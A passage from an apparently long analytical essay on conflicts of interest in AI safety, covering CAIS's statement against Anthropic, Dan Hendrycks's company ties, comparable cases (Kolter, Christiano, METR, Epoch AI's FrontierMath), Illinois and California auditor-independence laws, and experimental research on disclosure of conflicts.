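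At least 80 people had signed at the launch, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and CAIS later counted more than 1,000. The signatories include both the physicist Max Tegmark and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who are among the best-known people warning of extinction from AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Others are the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and a former prime minister of Nepal. Igor Babuschkin, the xAI co-founder whom Hendrycks had emailed in 2023, is among the first five names on the page. Hendrycks is listed last, and Kim was not on the list displayed there.

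The mix of signatories makes it hard to attribute the whole statement to one hidden motive. It is weaker evidence that the accusations are true, because most of the signatories have no special knowledge of how Anthropic works. A mathematician's signature, for example, shows that a very intelligent person is worried but provides little evidence about the company's lobbying.

CAIS wrote in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it had "joined" a coalition in signing the statement, but wrote in its newsletter, *AISN #86*, that it had led the effort. The newsletter's account is more accurate, since the statement's contact addresses belong to CAIS and reporters named CAIS as the organizer almost at once. Someone who read only the press release would have taken CAIS for one signatory among many, and readers need to know who runs a campaign to judge its independence.

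Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National, and no later reply seems to be public. We can infer little from its silence, because US securities rules restrict what a company can say around a share sale, and lawyers usually advise saying as little as possible. The sale does not seem to have suffered, as Anthropic raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, a record, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*.

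### How well CAIS's three charges hold up

CAIS supported the statement by accusing Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while promoting it to investors as an advantage, dropping a promise to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. Constantin (2026) summarizes these charges in *‘Not a safe AI company’*.

The charge about self-improving AI is based on Anthropic's own statements. The company has warned that full self-improvement might make humans more likely to lose control of AI. In its filing for the share sale, it described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude, its AI model, helps to build the next. By September, Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions. A company must disclose anything so important to its business to investors, but it does not have to present it as a selling point.

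It is less clear whether this is hypocrisy. Anthropic has long argued that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better for developers who care about safety to lead the field. Hendrycks gave much the same reason for joining xAI in 2023. The argument may be wrong in both cases, but he can hardly treat Anthropic's use of it as proof of bad faith when he relied on it himself.

The facts behind the charge about pausing are also correct. Under a policy first published in 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain risk levels without the required protections, even if this meant pausing while competitors continued. It removed that unilateral commitment in February 2026, as Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains. The signatories' claim that Anthropic did this "quietly" is unfair, because the company published the new policy and the press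 covered the change at the time.

Months earlier, CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* had discussed the same problem in more general terms. It described a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up AI development, and faster development pushes companies to weaken their commitments further. On that account, competition is the main cause, and any developer in Anthropic's position would face the same pressure. The argument supports binding laws but gives little reason to single out Anthropic.

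The lobbying charge is the hardest to assess. CAIS says Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York while publicly supporting oversight. If the California bill it means is SB 1047, Anthropic asked for changes in July 2024, got several of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. CAIS and Anthropic may reasonably disagree about whether those changes weakened or improved the bill. CAIS was not neutral in that dispute, because its sister organization had sponsored the original text.

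Stronger evidence appeared within two weeks of the statement. *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, by Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, criticized a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had been privately circulating. "Self-serving" is a fair description of the draft if he has read the leaked text correctly. By his account, the government could stop the training of a dangerous model only by proving to a single court in Washington, in a detailed case, that the risk was imminent and that no milder measure would work. The order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. The draft would also stop states from requiring developers to publish safety plans or report incidents, which would undo most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York.

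The weakest part of the statement is its conclusion that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". If this means that Anthropic's work could end in disaster, most of the safety researchers who signed would say the same of every leading developer. If it means that Anthropic is no safer than its rivals, the signatories needed to compare them but did not. Exame points out that the statement is not a technical test of Anthropic's models. The company has also set up a trust that can elect most of its board, and it has gone to court against the White House rather than remove some restrictions on military use of its models. CAIS responds that Anthropic deserves special attention because it trades on a reputation for safety. That is a good reason to hold Anthropic to its promises, but investors who read only the headline could easily conclude that its competitors are safer.

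### Whose interests the campaign served

If people trusted Anthropic less, its rivals would benefit, including xAI and Meta, which owns part of Scale AI. Hendrycks, CAIS's director, had advised both xAI and Scale AI, so a critic could have argued that he was helping his former associates, but none appears to have done so.

The closest thing to it is an attack on the campaign from the opposite political direction. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* accuses CAIS and several other groups behind the statement of seeking power for themselves through laws that would restrict computing and research. Its writer does not mention xAI, Scale or Hendrycks's advisory work. The writer also assumes that the signatories all want to stop AI development altogether, which cannot be true of Verdon or of Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the open-source AI company Hugging Face.

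If someone had raised the advisory roles, the accusation would have had some force. Hendrycks seems to have avoided criticizing xAI in public while he advised it, and he then led a public campaign against one of its competitors. Loyalty to Musk or former colleagues could explain both.

But other evidence points away from that explanation. Hendrycks said he held no shares in xAI or Scale, so he had nothing obvious to gain if Anthropic lost customers to them. CAIS had also just chosen a president who was suing xAI, which it would have been unlikely to do if it wanted to protect the company. Anthropic was a customer of Gray Swan, and the campaign could have been inconvenient for Hendrycks's co-founders there, who were the people he knew best in the industry. CAIS had another reason for caution because its largest known donor was the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic.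 Most importantly, anyone can check the first two charges against documents that Anthropic published.

Some of the other signatories had clearer interests than Hendrycks did. Babuschkin now runs another AI company, River AI, and as a co-founder of xAI he may still own shares in its parent. The chief executive of the Authors Guild signed after a long dispute between authors and Anthropic over the company's use of pirated books. Phil Aroneanu signed as the founder of Irreplaceable, one of four advocacy groups that had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX six days earlier over the dangers of uncontrolled AI. The form for new signatories has fields for a name, an email address, a title and an affiliation, but not for shareholdings or lawsuits. CAIS could easily have asked about these, and doing so would have strengthened its case against Anthropic, which it accused of hiding commercial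 motives behind a concern for safety.

### When Hendrycks stopped advising companies

Hendrycks had apparently stopped advising companies by the time of the statement. According to an aggregator, he wrote in a post from about that date that he no longer does such work because companies are too constrained to improve matters much. The post does not seem to be available, so its exact wording and date cannot be confirmed.

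Other records only narrow the range of possible dates. SCAI, the Singapore conference, still listed him as xAI's safety adviser in April 2025, and that July he spoke about xAI's testing with what looked like inside knowledge. He signed the November 2026 statement only as executive director of CAIS. If the aggregator is right, he left his advisory posts between July 2025 and November 2026. He may have left them at different times, and neither xAI nor Scale appears to have announced his departure.

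If Hendrycks still advised xAI in June 2026, CAIS's director was helping a company that its president, Kim, was suing. That would have been very difficult to sustain, since xAI could hardly share confidential information with a colleague of someone suing it. Hendrycks had probably already left or soon did, but this is an inference from how awkward the arrangement would have been.

If he stopped advising for the reported reason, that companies are too constrained for advice to matter much, he has largely abandoned his 2023 argument for joining xAI. His experience there would support the change. Kim's account, if true, also supports it, since even an employee who says the owner supported him could not get safety measures adopted.

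The same reasoning makes Anthropic look less blameworthy. Hendrycks's reported explanation better fits a company that competition forced to weaken its promises than one that never meant them.

### The groups that did not sign

Hendrycks reportedly also said that other AI safety groups privately agreed with the statement but would not sign because they feared for their relationships or funding. He named none of them, which is understandable if they spoke to him in confidence, but nobody else can check the claim. The claim also suits him, because it lets him present the absence of well-known groups as a sign of hidden support.

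CAIS made a broader version of the argument in its newsletter, writing that Anthropic's leaders had built most of the AI safety field and were "roughly its sole funder", and that this discouraged criticism. This greatly exaggerates their role in the field in 2026. CAIS's own largest known donor is the foundation of Moskovitz, who is an investor in Anthropic but not one of its leaders. The argument is more reasonable as a warning about the future. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and after the share sale those gifts could be larger than anything the field has received before. Small nonprofits that hope for some of that money have an obvious reason to avoid criticizing the company.

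Many safety organizations were willing to be impolite. The leaders of the Future of Life Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ControlAI and the French group CeSIA all signed. Wiblin publicly attacked Anthropic's draft bill without needing to sign anything, and he criticized OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the same episode. He also called for many more people to hold AI companies to account, so he seems to agree with CAIS that there is too little criticism, but not that Anthropic is the only problem.

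Groups could have refused for reasons other than fear. Some think Anthropic is the most responsible of the leading developers, as CAIS acknowledged. Others may have disliked the mocking title, or thought it unfair to name one company when several were doing the same thing.

Hendrycks's explanation is still plausible, partly because of his own history. Openly criticizing xAI would have put his relationship with the company at risk, and he seems to have kept quiet. Both he and the groups he says were afraid to sign may have had other reasons.

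## How other AI safety leaders and evaluators handle company ties

Hendrycks is one of many safety experts with ties to AI companies. Few people understand the newest models well enough to judge them, and most of those people have worked for a developer or need its permission to test unreleased models. Zico Kolter, Paul Christiano, and the nonprofits METR and Epoch AI, which test or measure AI, have each handled their ties differently. In each case, it helps to know what the tie was, when the public learned of it, what the person or group gave up, and whether an outsider could check.

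### Kolter at Gray Swan and OpenAI

Kolter is the closest comparison because he co-founded the same company, Gray Swan. OpenAI appointed him to its board in early August 2024, about two weeks after Gray Swan announced Hendrycks's divestment. OpenAI's notice named him as Gray Swan's chief technical adviser, so the connection was public from the start. That title doesn't show that he co-founded the company, but he has not hidden this. A 2025 speaker biography, Datadog's *Zico Kolter*, gives both titles.

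In September 2024, Kolter became chair of OpenAI's board safety committee, which can delay a new model until the company has dealt with safety concerns. He replaced Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI seemed to have removed Altman because of concerns about conflicts of interest, since an executive who wants to sell a product is badly placed to decide whether it is safe. Kolter, a university professor, was an improvement, but his company sells the kind of testing that OpenAI uses to show that its models are safe, and by 2026 OpenAI was a customer.

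If Kolter still owns part of Gray Swan, he gains when OpenAI buys more from it. His committee could influence those purchases, for example by asking for more outside red-teaming before a release. He also has a reason to avoid antagonizing OpenAI, because it is a customer. And he helps oversee OpenAI while his company earns money from OpenAI's rivals.

Kolter's conflict is probably more serious than the one Hendrycks had in July 2024, because Kolter oversees an actual customer and not just a possible one. But his financial interest mostly favors more testing, which is roughly what a safety committee should want. A chair who owned a lot of OpenAI stock would have a worse conflict, because they would profit from fast releases.

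Kolter is not known to have given up any company ties. Neither he nor OpenAI has published terms for his recusal, although a simple rule could keep him out of any decision about hiring or paying a testing company. OpenAI may have such a rule internally, but outsiders have no way to check. The other directors could enforce it, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who spent a year reviewing OpenAI's governance before its restructuring in October 2025, could ask about it.

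Kolter has not publicly replied to the charge of a conflict, perhaps because hardly anyone has made it. He comes closest in The Bradford Era's *CMU director Zico Kolter joins OpenAI board focused on safety* (2024), where he says, "You can't rely on companies to do all their own auditing." This is a good argument for outside testing, but Kolter sells such testing, so he would be expected to make it.

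Oddly, Hendrycks faced a public campaign over Gray Swan and Kolter did not. This is probably because many of Hendrycks's critics wanted to defeat SB 1047, and attacking Kolter would not have helped them. Kolter's job has since attracted attention for other reasons. O'Brien (2025) suggested in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* that it may be one of the most important roles in the technology industry.

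### Christiano at OpenAI and in government

On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI's commercial arm, announced that Christiano was joining its board and Kolter's committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had become a director of both the charity and the company, but the foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

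From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the same problem. He advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates new AI models. Some press reports called him a former official, but the foundation describes his government post in the present tense.

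Holding both positions creates a conflict of interest. A government adviser should judge OpenAI's models as strictly as any other company's, but a director of the charity that controls OpenAI has a duty to the charity, which also owns a large stake in the company.

The foundation said in a footnote to its announcement that Christiano, as a government adviser, will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all evaluations of AI models. The second recusal is sensible because he could otherwise help decide how harshly the government judged Anthropic or Google, and OpenAI would benefit from a bad result for either.

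The recusal rules out a large part of his government work, since much of it has been evaluating frontier models. The footnote leaves unclear whether the government's general testing standards, which affect OpenAI along with everyone else, count as related to OpenAI. It also leaves unclear whether he will leave the room when OpenAI's directors discuss how to deal with CAISI. He may know how the government tests models and how OpenAI's competitors performed, and he will still have that knowledge at board meetings.

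Federal criminal law partly backs his promise by barring government employees from taking part in particular matters that affect the finances of an organization they serve as a director. Ethics officials at the Commerce Department can advise him on which matters that covers. The public can read the footnote but cannot see whether he follows it. Any pay he gets from the foundation is not public, nor is any stake he may have kept from his first job at OpenAI.

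Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported criticism that AI companies were trying to influence regulation by hiring senior officials. The foundation described the appointment differently, calling Christiano "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate.

Christiano's statement gives some support to that description. According to *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* (Raj, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

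Hendrycks is not known to have said anything as critical about xAI while he advised it. But it is easier to warn about the whole industry than to object to one decision. Mint noted that Christiano did not repeat the attacks on specific companies that Jacob Coxon had made when he left Anthropic the day before. Christiano will face a harder test if the committee approves a release he thinks is dangerous.

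Christiano's reason for joining resembles the one Hendrycks gave in 2023. He said that OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. Christiano has a better chance of making that happen because he sits on a committee with formal authority over safety, whereas Hendrycks was an adviser whom xAI was free to ignore.

### METR and unpaid testing

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, began as a team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center. It measures what AI agents can do on their own and studies whether developers are on track to lose control of them. Much of this work requires access to unreleased models and confidential documents, which only the developers can provide.

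METR is funded mainly by donations and says on its website that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its rule does not mention investors in AI companies, who may be just as keen for a company to look safe. CAIS is less strict than METR, since it took a grant from OpenAI's nonprofit.

METR does accept free access to models and free tokens, the units developers use to charge for model use. It says the providers have included Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and it describes the quantity of tokens as significant but does not give their value. METR uses the access and tokens for engineering and general research as well as for tests. They could be worth a lot at market prices, and a developer could withdraw them at any time. Refusing money therefore removes one conflict of interest, but METR still depends on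 companies it may need to criticize.

Refusing company money also makes it harder for METR to hire. Its founder, Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has to assess increasingly complicated arguments about why a model is safe. That work requires researchers who could otherwise work for the developers, so METR has to compete for staff with the richest companies in the industry while turning down their fees.

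METR's reply to doubts about its independence is to publish its rules and admit where they fall short. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* goes further than most organizations would. METR wrote there that its need for good relations with companies had affected both the design of the project and smaller decisions along the way:

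- It offered the companies a "silent exit", presumably meaning that they could withdraw without METR announcing it.
- It set a fairly high bar for contesting the passages that companies wanted to remove.
- It removed some supporting details without flagging each removal in the text.
- In some cases, it refrained from making an unflattering claim.

The companies also saw a draft a week before publication. METR told them it was giving notice, not asking for approval, but it made minor edits after their comments.

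Hendrycks had the same interest in keeping his access to xAI, but METR has been much more open about the effects of that interest. Even so, readers of the METR report cannot tell which claims METR held back or which companies they concerned. METR's ties can also be confidential. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's six levels of sensitive information, which cover its relationships with developers and its funding as well as secret models.

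Other evaluators think refusing payment is the wrong approach. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in older industries. Apollo, which also tests developers' models, charges market rates, refuses fees that depend on the result, and recuses staff with a financial interest in the matter.

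Apollo's approach is easier to expand because it does not depend on donors staying interested. But an evaluator that relies on fees wants its customers to come back, even if the fee is fixed. METR has a milder version of this problem, since it also wants companies to invite it back.

### Epoch AI and OpenAI's mathematics problems

Epoch AI is a research organization that tracks AI progress. In November 2024, it announced FrontierMath, a set of new, very difficult mathematics problems that it kept unpublished so that developers could not train models on them. The best models solved fewer than 2%. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%. Epoch updated its FrontierMath paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its support.

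OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, the math benchmark on which it claimed a record with its o3 model. A contractor for Epoch complained about this in January 2025 in the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and according to the post, they did not know about OpenAI's role even after the o3 announcement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that most of them had believed only Epoch would use their work.

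Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but could not share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

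These terms excuse only part of Epoch's silence. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly as the sponsor, and had asked for that permission before the November announcement. But Epoch admitted that the contract did not stop it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work. It could also have refused to sign a contract that let a sponsor decide when to disclose the sponsorship.

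The secrecy mattered because OpenAI had an advantage over its competitors. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. There is no public evidence that it broke this promise, but outsiders could not check. The 50 withheld solutions were meant to provide a check, since a model that had memorized answers should do noticeably worse on problems whose answers its developer had never seen. In January 2025, Epoch was still finalizing that set, so no one could use it to judge the December score.

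CAIS handled a similar situation better, because when the organizers announced Humanity's Last Exam, the press could name Scale AI as its sponsor.

Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both to the public without waiting for complaints. It needed this rule because OpenAI had already commissioned a harder set of problems. Epoch's *Our funding* now also lists its funders, with dates and amounts. It shows nine grants from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, totaling about $47.8 million by October 2026. Almost half came from one grant that month.

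Like CAIS, Epoch therefore relies heavily on a funder linked to Dustin Moskovitz, but anybody can see the amounts and take them into account.

### How Illinois and California define an independent auditor

In all four cases, people or organizations set their own rules. In 2026, two states began to define in law what makes an auditor independent, which the July text of SB 1047 had not done.

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, signed on July 6, as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and, together with their affiliates, earn over $500 million a year. From January 1, 2028, they must hire an outside auditor each year to check their compliance with the law's safety duties. The House passed the bill 110 to 0. The Senate's text,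 the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, should match the final law, because LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no House amendments.

Under SB 315, a developer cannot hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. An auditing firm that owns OpenAI shares could not audit OpenAI, and neither could a firm OpenAI had invested in. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount can depend on the result.

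The Act does not define "financial interest". The term plainly covers shares, but a court could decide either way on an ordinary contract. For example, a firm that sells a developer $2 million of testing software a year would have a strong reason to be lenient if it audited that developer, even though it owns no part of the company.

The rule is also less strict for individual employees. The ban applies to the auditor the developer hires, which would normally be a firm. If one of the firm's employees has a conflict, the firm must list it in the audit report, along with its procedures for managing conflicts. Read literally, the Act might allow an employee who owns a few of the developer's shares to work on the audit as long as the firm discloses this in the report. The developer must publish the report within 30 days but can redact trade secrets and some other sensitive information.

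Anthropic, which the law will regulate, helped to shape the clause. According to The X Radio, legislators clarified the auditors' qualifications and the content of the audit after hearing concerns from the company, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and an advocacy group called Secure AI. The final text requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. This is reasonable, but few firms have that experience.

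California's frontier AI law requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators but does not require an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. AB 1405, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, regulates the auditors. CIO Dive reported that he signed it together with SB 813, which covers how outside organizations can verify that AI systems comply with state law.

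From 2029, nobody may sell or carry out an audit of an AI system's compliance with California law without joining a state register. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets these limits on who can do the work:

- An auditor cannot take the job if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence or objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count by itself.
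- It cannot evaluate its own work, including any system, control or assessment that it materially helped to design or run for the developer.
- The individuals doing the audit cannot seek or accept a job with the developer while they are working on it.
- The auditor cannot assign anybody who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

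Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead. The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general.

California's definition is broader than Illinois's and clearly covers business contracts. It is weaker in one respect than an earlier draft, which barred auditors from working for the developer for 12 months after an audit. The final version lets them start negotiating for a job as soon as the audit ends, and an auditor who hopes to be hired soon afterward has much the same reason to be lenient as one who is already applying.

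The rule against reviewing one's own work may make the best-qualified evaluators choose between testing a developer's models and auditing the developer. If Apollo tests a model for a developer, and the developer relies on those results to comply with the law, Apollo probably cannot audit that compliance. METR could have the same problem, and a regulator would also have to decide whether METR's free tokens are a business relationship that impairs its independence.

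### Whether a law's supporters can audit under it

Neither AB 1405 nor the audit rules in SB 315 mention lobbying, so someone who campaigned for either law can audit under it as long as they have no prohibited tie to the developer.

Rules like these would therefore not have resolved the dispute over Hendrycks. If SB 1047 had included them, Gray Swan could have audited a developer even if Hendrycks had kept his shares and led the campaign for the bill. The rules could have restricted only its audits of its own customers. California's rules would have barred a developer that bought Shade, Gray Swan's testing tool, from hiring the company to judge whether tests made with Shade were adequate, but Illinois's rules might have allowed it.

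Neither state addressed Gorrell's complaint about people profiting from a market they helped create. Their rules protect auditors from developers' influence but leave future auditors free to influence legislators. A ban on this would exclude some of the few people who understand the work, and legislators can already discount lobbyists' advice because they expect lobbyists to want something. But an advocacy group could still push for strict qualifications that it already meets and then offer its services.

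California's ban on any "other interest or relationship" that would impair objectivity could plausibly cover campaigning against a particular company. If CAIS wanted to audit Anthropic after organizing a public statement that it "is not a safe AI company", Anthropic would have good grounds to object. California's Government Operations Agency, which runs the register, can adopt further standards on independence, so it could settle this question and add a rule on lobbying.

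### Hendrycks beside the other four

Hendrycks is the only one of the three individuals known to have given up shares, and he did so only after critics pressed him. Christiano announced his recusal on the day of his appointment, but it covers only his government work. Outsiders can verify very little in any of these cases, although Epoch AI now publishes the most about its finances.

| Case | Tie | When the public learned of it | What the person or group gave up | Who could check |
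|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Gray Swan, 2024 | Co-founder with a stake, while leading the groups that backed SB 1047 | July 16, 2024, two weeks after he testified for the bill | His whole stake, after a week of criticism; its size and recipient are not public | Gray Swan and its owners |
| Hendrycks, xAI and Scale AI, 2024 | Adviser for $1 and $12 a year | xAI: at its launch in July 2023. Scale AI: November 2024, from his LinkedIn profile | Market pay and shares, by his account | The two companies |
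| Kolter | Gray Swan co-founder who chairs the safety committee overseeing OpenAI, a customer | August 2024, on his appointment to the board | Nothing known | OpenAI's other directors; state attorneys general could ask |
| Christiano | Director of the OpenAI Foundation and US government adviser | September 9, 2026, on his appointment | Government work on OpenAI and on all model evaluations | Federal ethics officials |
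| METR | Free access and tokens from developers whose models it tests | Its website and reports disclose the tie | Money from AI companies and gifts from frontier developers' staff | Readers can check its published rules and reports, but not what it left out |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI paid for and owned 300 FrontierMath problems | Funding: December 2024. Ownership and access: January 2025 | The freedom to keep sponsors secret, under its new disclosure rule | Anyone can read its list of funders; only Epoch and OpenAI can check how OpenAI used the problems |

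## Whether disclosure, token pay and divestment protect judgement

Hendrycks took $1 a year from xAI and later gave up his Gray Swan shares. Researchers have studied such remedies mostly among doctors and among volunteers playing games for small sums. The results are discouraging for disclosure alone and more encouraging for refusing a conflict at the start. No study seems to cover the heads of safety nonprofits, so the research applies to CAIS only by analogy, and in places the analogy is weak.

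### Warnings and exaggerated advice

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore argued in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. Their evidence came from a game with jars of coins, which Cain's dissertation of the same title describes in detail.

The 147 players were undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon. Estimators saw each of six jars for about ten seconds from three feet away and guessed its value. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value, which an estimator read before guessing.

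Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, so they had no conflict. In two other groups, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In only one of those two groups, a bold note under the suggestion told estimators about this incentive. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Secret conflict | Disclosed conflict |
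|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure roughly doubled the exaggeration. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested values $3.32 above their own private estimates, while those with a disclosed conflict went $7.10 above. Cain suggests that advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate, and may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. The estimators became more sceptical, but they discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more, while the advice had risen by $4.

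Players in this game tended to guess too low, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. The drop in their earnings also just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Cain therefore ran a second version with 261 people and the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses, which players estimated more accurately. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,500 on average, those with a secret conflict about $236,000 and those with a disclosed one about $255,000. Disclosure affected players' earnings in much the same way as before.

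There is no sign that disclosing his ties led Hendrycks to exaggerate, and his situation differed from that of the advisers in the coin game. Those advisers were anonymous, and nobody could check their suggestions before acting on them. Hendrycks spoke under his own name about a bill that anyone could read, and well-funded opponents were looking for mistakes. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) found that disclosure can reduce bias where advisers think the norm is to put clients first, and increase it where they think the norm is to look after themselves. The head of a charity presumably works under a norm closer to the first.

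The problem with how listeners respond probably carries over better. In another experiment Cain describes, 112 students saw a figure that was 50% too high or too low before answering questions such as the population of the United States. Some were warned that the figure came from a person trying to push their answers up or down. The figures still skewed their answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. Other research he cites found that people often keep part of a belief after learning that the evidence for it was worthless.

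This makes it more important that Hendrycks testified before Gray Swan became public knowledge. Legislators who learned of his stake later would have had to discount an argument they had already absorbed, which people do badly. They did, however, have until late August to hear from the other side.

Researchers still disagree about how harmful disclosure is. Cain and Banker (2020) argued in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that the experiments in which disclosure helps are often unrealistic, because they make it too obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. That objection fits AI policy well. Hardly anyone who knows Hendrycks's work thinks he invented his fears to sell software, so a listener told about his shares might not suspect a lie and might not discount his claims at all.

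### Refusing a conflict that would become public

In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested what happens when advisers can get rid of their conflict of interest, which the advisers in the coin game could not do.

In their game, an adviser saw a grid of 900 dots and knew how many were filled in. The advisee saw only nine of the dots and had to estimate the total number filled in. In the first experiment, with 97 pairs, every adviser earned more if the advisee guessed too high. Disclosure again made the advice worse, with advisers overstating the number by an average of 92 dots when they had to reveal this incentive and by 29 when they did not.

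In the second experiment, 101 advisers chose between earning $5 if their advisee's estimate was within ten dots of the true number and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. When their choice would stay secret, 63% took the $10 offer, which gave them a conflict of interest, compared with 33% when they would have to disclose it. The share of advisees with accurate estimates rose from 14% to 35% with disclosure. Advisers who refused the conflict earned less on average, and most of them gave ethical reasons for refusing.

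A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, added a group who could choose whether to disclose. In this experiment, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict of interest when it was kept secret, 16% when disclosure was compulsory and about 24% when disclosure was voluntary. Everyone in the voluntary group who refused the conflict told the advisee so.

Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports this. *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2024) studied a US law that made drug companies report what they give to doctors. Spending on meals fell significantly after the law, but spending on travel did not clearly change.

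Hendrycks's arrangement with xAI looks very much like the choice that Sah and Loewenstein's advisers made. He knew the role would be public, turned down shares, and told people so. Gray Swan was different because it operated in secret while he was promoting SB 1047. He must have expected his stake to come out at the launch, but for months he could hold it without having to explain it. A rule requiring witnesses to declare their holdings before testifying would have forced the decision earlier. He gave up the stake within nine days of the launch, so under such a rule he might well have given it up before he testified, or never taken it.

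In the same experiments, advisees who learned that an adviser had refused a conflict of interest rated the advice as more trustworthy. This was reasonable in the game, because refusing removed the adviser's whole incentive to mislead. At xAI, refusing shares removed only Hendrycks's financial interest, but someone who hears "$1 a year and no equity" may conclude that he has no conflict and trust him more than the arrangement justifies.

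### Twenty-dollar meals and one-dollar salaries

The best evidence on whether small payments matter comes from medicine. *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) linked federal records of company payments with the prescriptions of 279,669 US physicians. Nearly all the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Doctors who had accepted a single meal promoting a drug were more likely to choose it over its competitors. The odds were 18% higher for the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin, 52% and 70% higher for two blood-pressure drugs, and more than twice as high for the antidepressant desvenlafaxine.

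Those ratios can make small differences sound large. Desvenlafaxine made up only 0.6% of prescriptions in its class, so doubling the odds means going from about 6 prescriptions in 1,000 to 13. The study also shows only an association, because sales representatives may have bought lunch for doctors who already liked the drug. But according to *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs* (2023), several later studies designed to isolate cause and effect strongly suggest that payments do change prescribing.

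One explanation is that people feel obliged to return even small favors. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* (2026) cites the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who watched Hare Krishna members press flowers on airport passengers and then ask for a donation. People who did not want the flower often paid anyway. The article concludes that rules allowing "modest" gifts are mistaken, since doctors mostly return the favor without noticing.

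Evidence about free lunches does not prove that a $1 payment can sway a safety researcher. A free lunch is a gift, whereas xAI got an expert's time and the use of his name for $1, so if either side owed a favor, it was the company.

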